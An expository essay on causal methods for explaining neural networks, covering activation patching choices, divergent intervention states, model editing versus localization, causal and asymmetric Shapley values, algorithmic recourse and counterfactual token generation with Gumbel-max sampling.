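Researchers commonly overwrite an activation with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on one other input. These can lead to different conclusions about the same unit. Suppose a network forecasts a storm when

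score = u + v + |w − 2| − 8

is positive. The unit u is always 5. Both v and w are 3 after a low reading and 1 after a normal one, and the two readings are equally common. The score is then 1 after a low reading and −1 after a normal one. The table shows what happens to the score of 1 when we overwrite a single unit.

| Unit | Set to zero | Set to its average | Set to its value after a normal reading |
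|---|---|---|---|
| u | −4 | 1 | 1 |
| v | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| w | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Setting units to zero makes u look the most important, although u carries no information about the barometer. This intervention removes everything a unit contributes, including any constant amount that the rest of the network relies on. Replacing a unit's value with its average keeps that constant and shows what happens if later layers receive a typical value instead of today's. It makes v and w look equally important, but only because w's average is 2, a value that w never takes. Copying in a unit's value from another input correctly identifies v as the unit through which the reading changes the forecast.

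The transfer is a narrower test because it compares two particular inputs. If the other input had also contained a low reading, transferring v would have changed nothing. So the claim that a unit "doesn't matter" is incomplete until we know what replaced the unit's value and, for a transfer, which inputs were used.

### States that no input produces

The average of w illustrates a more general problem, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines. An intervention is divergent if it puts the network into a state that it does not reach by itself on inputs of the relevant class.

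Unnatural states are hard to avoid when an intervention exchanges coordinates between natural states. Suppose the natural states of two units fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc at a distance of 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that exchanging coordinates always gives a natural state only if the natural states include every combination of the coordinates' values.

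Grant and colleagues also looked for divergence in language models with seven or eight billion parameters, using three methods: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search on Alpaca's price task. They measured the average distance one would have to move the altered activations to turn them into the natural ones. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They say this doesn't by itself make the methods' conclusions wrong.

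Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim. Suppose two neurons, h₁ and h₂, have the values 2 and 1 after a low reading, and later layers use only their sum. Setting them to 3 and 0 produces an unnatural state, but the sum is still 3, so nothing downstream changes. This is harmless if the claim is about the effect of the sum, but it could mislead somebody who wants to know how much each neuron contributes.

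Grant and colleagues call a divergence "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that is normally silent, and they give a small network in which this happens. Four activations feed three hidden units:

g₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

g₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

g₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs "A" if g₁ + g₂ + g₃ is positive and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to a B state should turn it into an A state.

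| State | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | g₁, g₂, g₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Second A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| First B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Second B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| First B plus the difference | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| Second B plus the difference | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Average of the two A states | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | B |

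The intervention works on both B states, but on the first it works only through g₃, which is never active in a natural state. A researcher who saw only the answers would think the experiment had confirmed how the network recognises an A. If we instead copy h₁ from the first A state into the first B state, we get exactly the first A state, and the answer changes through g₁, as it normally would.

Grant and colleagues check their diagnosis by moving the altered states to the nearest point between the two A states. The answer goes back to "B", which they take to confirm that divergence caused the change. But that nearest point is the average in the last row, which no input produces either, and the network doesn't classify it as an A. Averaging can therefore be as unnatural as the original intervention, and the activity of g₃ is better evidence for the diagnosis.

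A harmful divergence can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third possible answer, C, and a context signal. The first altered B state then gives "A" if the signal is below 0.75 and "C" if it is above. At a signal of 0.9, no natural state gives "C". An experimenter who tested only signals below 0.75 would miss the "C" answer.

Their remedy changes how distributed alignment search looks for a rotation. For each transfer, they take natural activations that already have the values the transfer is meant to produce, and penalise the search for ending up far from them. If ĥ is the altered state and h* is the natural target, the penalty is

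½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

where the cosine measures how closely the two point in the same direction. On Alpaca's price task, a small weight on this penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. In a simulated task with ten classes, a version that used only the penalty cut the average distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 0.99 either way. The rotations it found also worked better on classes that were spaced differently from those in training. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway, and that they have no general method for recognising the harmful cases.

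Nor should we always want to avoid divergence. Another of their examples computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

where h₁ and h₂ are always equal and the sign of y determines the answer. If we copy h₂ from the state (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1), y changes from 1 to −1, just as if h₂ decided the answer. On natural inputs h₁ and h₂ cancel, and only h₃ and h₄ decide it. Yet h₂ does affect y and, as in the earlier example of cancelling paths, only an unnatural state can reveal it. The experiment is right about the wiring, but it would be a mistake to cite h₂ when explaining why two ordinary inputs received different answers.

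### One feature in two neurons

The two neurons in the earlier example are 2 and 1 after a low reading. Suppose that both are 0 after a normal one, and let F, the network's "low pressure" feature, be their sum. Setting h₁ to 0 after a low reading lowers F from 3 to 1 because h₁ is part of F, not because it causes F.

The philosopher Carl Craver has proposed a test, which he calls mutual manipulability, for whether a part belongs to the mechanism behind some larger phenomenon. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises the test as requiring that an ideal intervention on the part can change the whole, and that an ideal intervention on the whole can change the part. The neuron h₁ seems to pass, since setting h₁ to 0 changes F, and setting F to 0 by switching off both neurons changes h₁.

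Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, object that this can't work with Woodward's conditions. Anything we do to change F also directly changes h₁ or h₂, because F is just their sum. Philosophers call such an intervention "fat-handed". The change in h₁ doesn't come about through F, so the second condition fails. If we insist on that condition, no neuron is ever part of a mechanism by Craver's test. If we say instead that F caused the change in h₁, we make being a part a way of being an effect. They show how to adapt Woodward's theory to avoid both results, but experiments then provide no evidence about what the parts are. They suggest an extra criterion, based on fat-handedness, to supply indirect evidence.

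*Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (Woodward 2022) argues that an intervention on a higher-level variable need not leave the lower level unchanged. If a variable F is the sum of two neurons' values, setting F to 3 means setting the neurons to values that add up to 3. Unlike a placebo effect, the neurons don't confound the experiment, because F can't change while both neurons stay fixed. *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (Woodward 2011) had already argued that Woodward's opponents were mistaken about what an experimenter should hold fixed.

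Woodward's opponents in these papers claim that higher-level properties have no effects of their own, which is a different dispute from the one about Craver's test. With his reply, we can say that F causes the forecast, but we can't use it to discover what F consists of. This may be enough for a neural network. Neuroscientists have to find out which cells make up a mechanism, but we defined F as a sum of two neurons, so we already know its parts.

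Setting F to 3 is ambiguous in practice, because h₁ and h₂ can add up to 3 as 2 and 1 or as 3 and 0. If the later layers use only the sum, either pair will do. But suppose a later unit blocks the storm forecast when h₁ − h₂ is greater than 2. Setting F to 3 then produces a storm forecast with 2 and 1 but not with 3 and 0, so "the effect of setting F to 3" has no single value. The natural pair, 2 and 1, is the sensible choice if we want to explain ordinary forecasts.

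### Where a fact is and where to edit it

In the early 2020s, researchers used interventions to find where language models store facts. One method, causal tracing, starts with a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and adds random noise to the model's encoding of "France", so that the model no longer answers "Paris". It then restores the original activations one layer at a time. A layer gets a high score if restoring it brings back the answer. The high-scoring layers seemed the natural place to edit weights to change the model's answer.

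Peter Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the tracing scores did not predict which layers were best to edit. They also criticised the common practice of confirming a location by editing it and checking that the model's behaviour changes. A successful edit doesn't show that editing works better where the tracing effect is stronger, that the edit had to be made in that place, or that the place was the best one available.

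*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) later took up the reverse question of whether a successful edit is evidence of where a fact is stored. An ordinary program shows why it might not be. Suppose the program looks up a country's capital in a table and prints it forty lines later. A programmer can change the answer for France by editing the table or by adding a special case just before the print command. The special case works even though the fact was never stored at that point in the program.

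Tracing and editing are different interventions, so the 2023 result doesn't refute causal explanation. Tracing changes activations during one run and keeps the weights fixed, so it can show which activations carried the answer on that prompt. Editing changes the weights, which replaces part of the mechanism for every later run, including runs on unrelated prompts. The result does undermine the inference from "restoring this layer brings back the answer" to "the fact is stored here, so this is where to change it". The noise added in tracing can also put the model into a state that no real prompt produces, which is a separate weakness of tracing scores.

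### Choosing the units

The network with the feature F has more than one correct causal graph. If we use the neurons as variables, the reading affects h₁ and h₂, and both affect the forecast. We can also describe the same two neurons by their sum F and difference D. The reading affects both F and D, but if later layers use only the sum, only F affects the forecast. We can use each graph to predict the results of interventions on its own variables. The low reading affects the forecast by two routes in the first graph and by one in the second.

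If a graph contained F as well as both neurons, its variables would not be modular, because setting F to 3 while setting both neurons to 0 is impossible. The causal Markov condition would also fail, because F and h₁ are correlated although neither causes the other, and if noise makes h₁ vary, they remain correlated among inputs with the same reading.

The features learned by a sparse autoencoder are a third choice of units. The autoencoder might represent F as one feature, or as two that are active in different seasons. If there are two, removing the summer feature doesn't affect a winter forecast, so someone who tested only winter prompts would leave that feature out of the graph. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction is also an intervention, and Grant and colleagues found that it produces divergent states.

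In *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), Aaron Mueller and colleagues organise the field around the choice of mediator, the variable through which a cause has its effect. They complain that researchers often leave their basic causal units undefined, and argue that the best units depend on the goal of a study. They want researchers to look for new mediators that strike a better balance between being easy to understand and needing little computation, and that capture more complex structure than the mostly linear ones in use. They also call for standard tests to compare types of mediator.

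A shared test could identify the units that best predict a network's behaviour, but which units we choose would still depend on the purpose of the explanation. An engineer who wants to prune neurons from the weather network needs the graph with h₁ and h₂, while a user who asks why it forecast a storm would find the graph with F more useful.

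## When is the do-calculus needed to explain an AI system?

Someone who can perform an intervention doesn't need the do-calculus to predict its result. A researcher who wants to know what a hidden unit does can overwrite its activation and rerun the network. The interchange interventions on Alpaca, for example, required no identification formula.

Outsiders can sometimes run the experiment too. Sani and colleagues recall that Google's image-labelling service labelled a picture of a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand "gun". When someone recoloured the skin light beige, the label changed to "monocular". This was a crude intervention, but it needed only the ability to submit pictures. (Google apologised but denied that there was evidence of systemic bias.)

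The do-calculus is useful when people can't run the intervention they are asking about. They may have only records of a closed system's past decisions, or their question may involve features of the world, such as a person's salary, that nobody can vary separately from their effects.

### A forecaster known only from its records

Suppose a closed forecasting service receives a barometer reading and a satellite picture. It forecasts a storm whenever the picture shows storm clouds, and ignores the barometer reading. Air pressure affects both inputs. The probabilities are the same as in the original barometer example, with storm clouds in the picture replacing the storm.

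An analyst who has only the records can work out whether the reading affects the forecast if the records include the pressure. Adjusting for pressure with the back-door formula gives a 0.5 probability of a storm forecast for either reading, so the reading has no effect. Without this adjustment, the effect looks large, because the service forecasts a storm on 74 per cent of days with a low reading and 26 per cent of days with a normal one.

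If the records contain only readings and forecasts, the effect of the reading on the forecast isn't identifiable, because a service that used only the reading could have produced the same records. Someone able to submit inputs could simply change the reading, keep the picture the same, and see that the forecast didn't change.

### Two features that always agree

Feature attribution methods divide the credit for a model's output among its inputs. Many of them use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. We start from the model's average output, reveal the features of one input in some order, and record how much each changes the expected output. A feature's credit is its average contribution over all orders. With two features, the first receives

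φ₁ = ½[v(x₁) − v(none)] + ½[v(x₁, x₂) − v(x₂)]

where v is the expected output when we know only the listed features.

To calculate v, we have to decide how to average over the unknown features. Conditional Shapley values use only the cases in the data that share the known features. Marginal Shapley values use all cases, so the known features don't affect the values used for the unknown ones.

Suppose a model outputs x₁, which is 1 or −1 equally often, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. For the input (1, 1), the two methods give these results:

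| Known features | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The conditional method gives each feature a credit of 0.5, and the marginal method gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a version of this example to argue that the conditional method is wrong, since it credits a feature that the model ignores. The creators of SHAP, a popular attribution program, had justified it in terms of conditional values and used marginal values as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal values are the right ones. They distinguish a feature of an object in the world from the number entered into the model. Whatever makes x₁ and x₂ agree in the world, we can enter 1 for x₂ and let x₁ vary as usual. Intervening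 on some inputs therefore leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, as the marginal method assumes.

However, the marginal method runs the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, where the method can combine "never married" with "husband". Such combinations can change the credit each input receives. Suppose a second model also outputs x₁, except that it outputs 2 for the input (−1, 1). The two models agree on every input in the data, but when the marginal method fixes only x₂ at 1, the second model's expected output is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5. Its marginal credits for the input (1, 1) are 0.25 for x₁ and 0.75 for x₂. These credits correctly describe how the program responds to its inputs, but they partly reflect its output for (−1, 1), which does not occur in the data.

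### One dataset, four causal graphs

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, ask how features in the world affect the prediction, including through other features. They define the expected output as

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where S is the set of known features, f is the model, and the intervention acts on the domain graph. The asymmetric values of Frye and colleagues use conditional averages instead, but consider only the orders in which known causes come before their effects.

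The table applies a comparison by Heskes and colleagues to the model that outputs x₁. Each entry gives the credit for x₁, then x₂, at the input (1, 1).

| Why the features agree | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ causes x₁ | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| x₁ causes x₂ | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| a hidden common cause | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
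| each affects the other | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also makes x₁ equal 1, so x₂ deserves some credit even though the model never reads it. If the two only share a cause, setting x₂ doesn't change x₁. The data are the same in all four rows, so we can't determine from them which causal credits are right.

A model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., shows why someone might want these values. It predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both days, which is cool for October and warm for December. The marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to the temperature. The asymmetric values attributed them mostly to the season, which affects the temperature, and the causal values attributed them to both the season and the temperature.

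Asymmetric Shapley values can also show indirect influence. In a model that Frye and colleagues trained to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict later features such as occupation and working hours. But asymmetric values depend on the assumed order of the features. When a network computes the "exclusive or" of two independent features and outputs 1, each feature is normally credited with 0.25. If we assume that the first comes before the second, their credits become 0 and 0.5, even if the first has no effect on the second.

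Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the application. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of value, and replaced up to ten features with their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. In another test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. For a model that used few of the genes, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because conditional values also give credit to informative genes that the model left out.

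The dispute seems to be mostly about which question to ask. If we ask what made the program produce its output, the relevant graph is the computation graph, and the marginal values correctly show that x₂ had no effect. If we ask what in the world led to the output, we need the causal values and a domain graph. Conditional values measure how informative each feature is about the output, which is useful but isn't a causal explanation of either kind. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sensibly recommends that researchers always state which version they calculate.

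The do-calculus is useful mainly for questions about the world rather than about the model. We can find marginal values by running the model on mixed inputs, but we can't vary the seasons to see how bike rentals respond. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes adding the model's output to the domain graph, with an arrow from each feature that the model uses. Because the model's function is known, an effect on its output can be unidentifiable only because of hidden common causes of the features.

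With d features, causal Shapley values require the results of up to 2^d different interventions. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) uses rule 3 of the do-calculus to reduce this number. If 20 causes form a chain leading to the outcome, only the cause we set that is closest to the outcome matters, so the 1,048,575 possible interventions have only 20 different results. Witter and colleagues also prove that all the interventions are identifiable from the graph if and only if the d single-feature interventions are. With 20 features, an analyst can therefore establish identifiability before starting by checking 20 interventions instead of about a million.

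### Learning a graph from a classifier's predictions

Sometimes nobody knows the graph. Sani and colleagues try to learn one that connects a classifier's predictions to features people can recognise. They use an algorithm called FCI, which tests which variables are independent given others and looks for causal claims common to all graphs that fit the results, including graphs with hidden common causes. It can connect a feature to the prediction in three ways:

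- An arrow from the feature to the prediction means that the feature is a cause.
- A two-headed arrow means that the feature isn't a cause but shares a hidden common cause with the prediction.
- An arrow with a circle at the feature's end means that the feature may be a cause, but a hidden common cause may also explain the association.

The researchers first tested the method on 5,000 simulated images of bars, circles and rectangles. Vertical bars and circles made a "yes" label more likely. Circles and horizontal bars made rectangles more likely, but rectangles had no effect on the label. A network learned to predict the label with 81 per cent accuracy, and the researchers then left circles off the list of features. FCI correctly found that vertical bars might be a cause of the prediction, and that rectangles and the prediction were associated only through a hidden common cause.

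The evidence for the hidden cause comes from a collider. Once we know whether an image has a vertical bar, we learn nothing more about the label from whether it has a horizontal bar. But if we also know that there is a rectangle, the absence of a horizontal bar makes a circle more likely, and therefore a "yes". This pattern shows that the rectangle is an effect of something linked to the prediction. The prediction can't have caused the rectangle, so the two must have a hidden common cause.

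The researchers then studied a network that sorted birds into nine groups with 87 per cent accuracy. They ran FCI on 50 random resamples of the data with 26 features, and wing shape and wing pattern were the most stable possible causes of the network's output. For a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays with 75 per cent accuracy, the most stable possible causes were collapsed lung tissue, infiltration (a hazy area on the X-ray) and fluid around the lung. SHAP and LIME, another attribution method, highlighted regions of pixels, so they couldn't show whether a wing's shape or its pattern mattered.

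This method can audit a closed system using only its predictions and labelled features. It assumes faithfulness and that no feature determines another. Its graph doesn't show how large an effect is. The bird and X-ray results look plausible, but Sani and colleagues had no known causal graph to check them against. They suggest editing images realistically to see whether the predictions change, which would require permission to submit new images.

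### Changing one concept in a text

Changing "he" to "she" in a CV tests how a language model's assessment responds to the pronoun. But the applicant's gender may also affect the education and work experience that the CV mentions. Suppose the model's score is a tenth of the applicant's years of experience, and career breaks leave women with two years less experience on average. Changing the pronouns then has no effect on the score, but the total effect of being a woman is −0.2.

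Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, built a benchmark for the total effect of a concept C on a model f:

E[f(text) | do(C = new value)] − E[f(text) | do(C = old value)]

They wrote structural causal models for CVs, patients' descriptions of symptoms, and interviews with nurses about workplace violence. GPT-4o turned each set of concept values into a text. To change a concept, they kept the noise, the writer's background and the text's outline fixed, recalculated the concepts that depend on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again. The difference between the explained model's outputs on the two texts is the correct answer for that case.

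Explanation methods were tested on five models. In the table, order-faithfulness is how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on an output.

| Method | Average error (0 is perfect) | Order-faithfulness (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| find a similar text, using a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| find a text with similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
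| have a language model rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Rewriting ordered the effects about as well as guessing would, even though the prompt specified which concepts to hold fixed and which could change. On CEBaB, an older benchmark of restaurant reviews, rewriting had done better than finding similar texts. People wrote CEBaB's altered reviews by editing the originals, and Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating such edits. In the new benchmark, a natural-looking edit is wrong if it doesn't follow the causal graph.

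The researchers also report that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 responded relatively little to race, gender and age, probably because of later training meant to reduce bias. But GPT-4o's results are mixed. Its sensitivity to race was lower than the true effect in the simulated data for CVs (0.42 compared with 0.64) and higher for workplace violence (0.72 compared with 0.48).

The benchmark's creators know the correct answers exactly because they wrote the causal models. For real CVs, we would first have to find out how gender affects education and experience. A method that does well on these synthetic texts might also do worse on real CVs.

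### Advice on getting a loan

Even complete access to a model doesn't tell people how to change its decision about them. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a bank that approves a loan if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 scores $200,000, so the bank refuses the application. An explanation based on the nearest successful input would suggest raising the salary to $100,000 or the savings to $30,000.

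But suppose people save 30 per cent of their salary, so that savings = 0.3 × salary + U, where U stands for everything else that affects savings. For this applicant, U is $2,500. If her salary rises to $85,000, her savings rise to $28,000 and her score is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so she needs a raise of $10,000 rather than $25,000.

Ignoring the domain graph can also produce advice that fails. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a model of rice yields is used to recommend moving to a higher field, but moving there also lowers the temperature by about 1 degree for every 100 metres, so the yield may not improve. They prove that changing only the features that differ in the nearest successful input is generally guaranteed to work if and only if those features have no effects on other features.

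The loan test by Chen and colleagues changed each feature while holding the others fixed, so it has the same weakness when used to advise applicants. It shows which inputs the model responds to, but not what an applicant should do.

To calculate the effect of a raise on this particular applicant, Karimi and colleagues assume that there are no hidden common causes and that we know the equations well enough to work out U. The do-calculus can't supply those equations. At best it can identify the average effect of a raise, and only if the domain graph is correct.

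### When the records cannot supply the answer

Even if an effect is identifiable, an analyst may have too few records to estimate it. Suppose the back-door formula requires adjusting for 20 yes-or-no features. These have 1,048,576 combinations, and 10,000 records can cover fewer than 1 per cent of them. The analyst then has to make an assumption about how the features combine, and the do-calculus doesn't provide one.

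Identification also relies on positivity, which means that each value we want to set has a probability above zero in every group we adjust for. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) explicitly assumes positivity for every combination of values.

The two features that always agree violate it. Suppose we have only records of the model that outputs x₁, and want to know the effect of x₂ on its output y. The back-door formula is

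P(y | do(x₂ = 1)) = Σ P(y | x₁, x₂ = 1) P(x₁), summed over the values of x₁

One of its terms is the probability of y when x₁ is −1 and x₂ is 1. This combination never occurs, so this probability is zero divided by zero. A model that outputs x₂ would have produced the same records, so we can't tell from the records which feature matters. If the features disagreed in one record out of 1,000, the effect would be identifiable, but 10,000 records would contain only about ten informative cases.

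Positivity fails in a neural network because the prompt determines every activation. So we never observe the same prompt with a different value of one activation in ordinary runs, but anyone with access to the network can create that case by overwriting the activation.

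## What counterfactuals can say about a single output

Someone who asks why a system gave a particular answer is asking about one run. An input's average effect over many runs may differ from its effect in that run.

### Two programs that no experiment can tell apart

Suppose a program receives an input X and flips a fair coin U, each of which is 0 or 1. It computes its output Y by one of two rules:

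- Y = U, so it prints the result of the coin flip.
- Y = X xor U, so it prints 1 if exactly one of X and U is 1.

As in Ibeling and Icard's coin example, both programs print 1 half the time whatever we set X to, so no experiment on X can distinguish them.

Suppose the input was 0 and the program printed 1. Under either rule, the coin must have landed on 1. If the input had been 1 and the coin had landed the same way, the first program would still have printed 1, but the second would have printed 0. So this output depended on the input only in the second program.

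The causal hierarchy theorem describes a gap between experiments and counterfactuals. A program that saves its random draws can be rerun with the same draws and a different input, which is impossible for something like the weather.

### Rerunning a sampled text

Language models usually contain randomness of this kind. At each step the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate piece of code, the sampler, draws one. If we change a word in the text and let the model continue, we can't tell whether the new continuation differs because of the change or because of new random draws.

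Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, solve this by reusing the noise. Their sampler chooses the token t with the highest value of

log pₜ + uₜ

where pₜ is the token's probability and uₜ is a random number drawn separately for each token from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right). This procedure, called Gumbel-max, selects each token with exactly the probability the network gave it. To find the counterfactual continuation, the program changes the word, recomputes the probabilities at each later position, and adds the same noise as before.

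In one example, Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a golden island, loses its treasure and sails away full of regret. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the same sampling noise. The next sentence stayed the same, but on the island Maeve wished for her lost love, and he came back. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the last few words of the story.

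They also replaced a random token in two models' answers to 2,000 questions. On average, the rest of each answer stayed closer to the original when they reused the noise than when they drew new noise.

A third experiment found an effect of sex on income that did not appear in the group medians. Llama 3 invented census records for 114 people with an income, and the median income was the same for men and women. But when the researchers changed "male" to "female" and kept the noise the same, the person's income usually stayed the same or fell, and when they changed "female" to "male", it usually stayed the same or rose.

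If nobody saved the noise, we have to infer it from the text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives a procedure for this. If the model wrote "rain", "rain" must have had the highest total of log-probability and noise. The procedure draws a plausible total for "rain" and lower totals for all the other tokens, then subtracts each token's log-probability to get its noise. Many noise values fit the same text, so the result is a range of possible counterfactual texts.

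Ravfogel and colleagues used counterfactuals to look for side effects of editing a model. They edited GPT2-XL, an older language model, to place the Louvre in Rome, and asked how it would have continued unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. The continuations typically differed from the originals by 10 to 15 per cent, whereas a perfectly targeted edit would have left them unchanged. Other ways of changing a model's behaviour were less precise. The edit also often failed to move the Louvre. In 75 sentences that originally placed it in Paris, the counterfactual versions named Rome only 54.6 per cent of the time. One version also changed the museum's founding date from 1308 to 1108 and credited the founding to a pope.

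### The choice of sampler

These results depend on the assumption that the sampler works by Gumbel-max. Suppose a model chooses the next word of a forecast with these probabilities:

| Prompt | "calm" | "rain" | "storm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| changed | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Given the original prompt, it wrote "rain". Would it have written "rain" if it had received the changed prompt?

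With Gumbel-max, the output would certainly still be "rain". The change multiplied the probability of "rain" by a larger factor than that of any other word, so "rain" still has the highest total of log-probability and noise.

Another common sampler lists the words in a fixed order, draws a number between 0 and 1, and picks the word at which the running total of probabilities reaches that number. If the words are in the table's order, the number must have been between 0.5 and 0.8 for the model to write "rain". With the changed prompt, "rain" covers the numbers from 0.2 to 0.7, so the model would have written "rain" with probability 2/3 and "storm" with probability 1/3. If "rain" came first in the order, the model would certainly have written it again. One could even design a sampler that would never have repeated it. All these samplers reproduce both rows of the table, so we could not find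 out which one the model used by experimenting on the prompt.

Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice of Gumbel-max partly by precedent. It belongs to a family of models that psychologists have used since the 1920s, in which each option receives its own random boost and the option with the highest total is chosen. If the boosts are independent, only Gumbel noise gives the probabilities that language models use. These points make Gumbel-max a reasonable convention, but they are weak evidence about how a particular computer drew a particular word.

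Gumbel-max also favours the original wording. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that it always raises the probability of the token the model actually produced. If the forecast had said "calm", for example, the counterfactual probability of "calm" would be 0.4, compared with 0.2 in a new run on the changed prompt. This is useful to someone who wants to revise a story while keeping most of it, but less so if the changed context calls for a different word to express the same idea.

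The ambiguity disappears if we know the sampler and the random noise it used, as Chatzi and colleagues did, or if the model always picks the most probable token. Otherwise, the claim that the model would have said the same thing is partly a claim about the sampler.

### An alert with two sufficient causes

Counterfactuals can also mislead when there is no randomness. Suppose a network issues a storm alert if its pressure detector, its cloud detector, or both fire. Today both fired. If we switch off either one alone, the alert still goes out. Under the simplest test, something is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it, so neither detector counts as a cause of the alert.

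Halpern and Pearl define causes in a way that avoids this result. Leaving out some technical restrictions, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X did have the value x, and the outcome did occur.
2. There is a way to fix some other variables so that the outcome occurs if X = x but would not occur if X had some other value.
3. X = x includes nothing unnecessary.

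If we fix the cloud detector at "off", the alert depends on whether the pressure detector fires, so the pressure detector's firing was an actual cause of the alert. By the same reasoning, the cloud detector's firing was also an actual cause.

Halpern later modified the definition, and *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) uses the newer version. Under it, we can hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. We can no longer switch off the cloud detector while testing the pressure detector, so neither detector counts as a cause by itself. Switching off both stops the alert, so the cause is that both fired. The newer definition identifies what an engineer would have to change to prevent the alert, while the older one seems closer to what people mean when they ask whether the pressure detector contributed.

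The newer definition works well when one cause pre-empts another. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle. But Billy's rock did not hit the intact bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. The same argument doesn't work for Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock hit the bottle and so we can't hold fixed that it missed.

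Self-repair in language models has a similar structure, with a backup that takes over when the main part fails. The definition gives a reason for freezing the later parts at their original values before removing the main one. Its results also depend heavily on which variables the model includes. If the model of the bottle included only the two throws and not whose rock hit the bottle, it would have the same structure as the storm alert and could not distinguish Suzy from Billy.

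Halpern and Pearl define an explanation as a fact that the listener doesn't know for certain but that would be an actual cause if true, whatever else she is unsure about. Suppose a user sees the storm alert but doesn't know which detectors fired. "The pressure detector fired" is an explanation for her because, under the original definition, it would be a cause whether or not the cloud detector also fired. If she already knew that the pressure detector had fired, she might instead need to hear that one detector is enough to trigger the alert. If the alert required both detectors, naming one would usually leave her asking about the other.

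### Causes that network methods miss

Researchers often look for the causes of a network's output by removing one part at a time. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this systematically misses redundant causes. He imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which activate a unit that predicts country names. To put numbers on this, suppose the unit's activation is

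b = 1 / (1 + exp(3 − 6a₁ − 6a₂))

where a₁ and a₂ are 1 if the neurons are active and 0 otherwise. The activation is about 0.05 if neither neuron is active, 0.95 if one is, and almost 1 if both are. Removing either neuron when both are active lowers it by only 0.05, while removing both lowers it by 0.95. A researcher who keeps only parts with an effect above 0.1 would discard both neurons.

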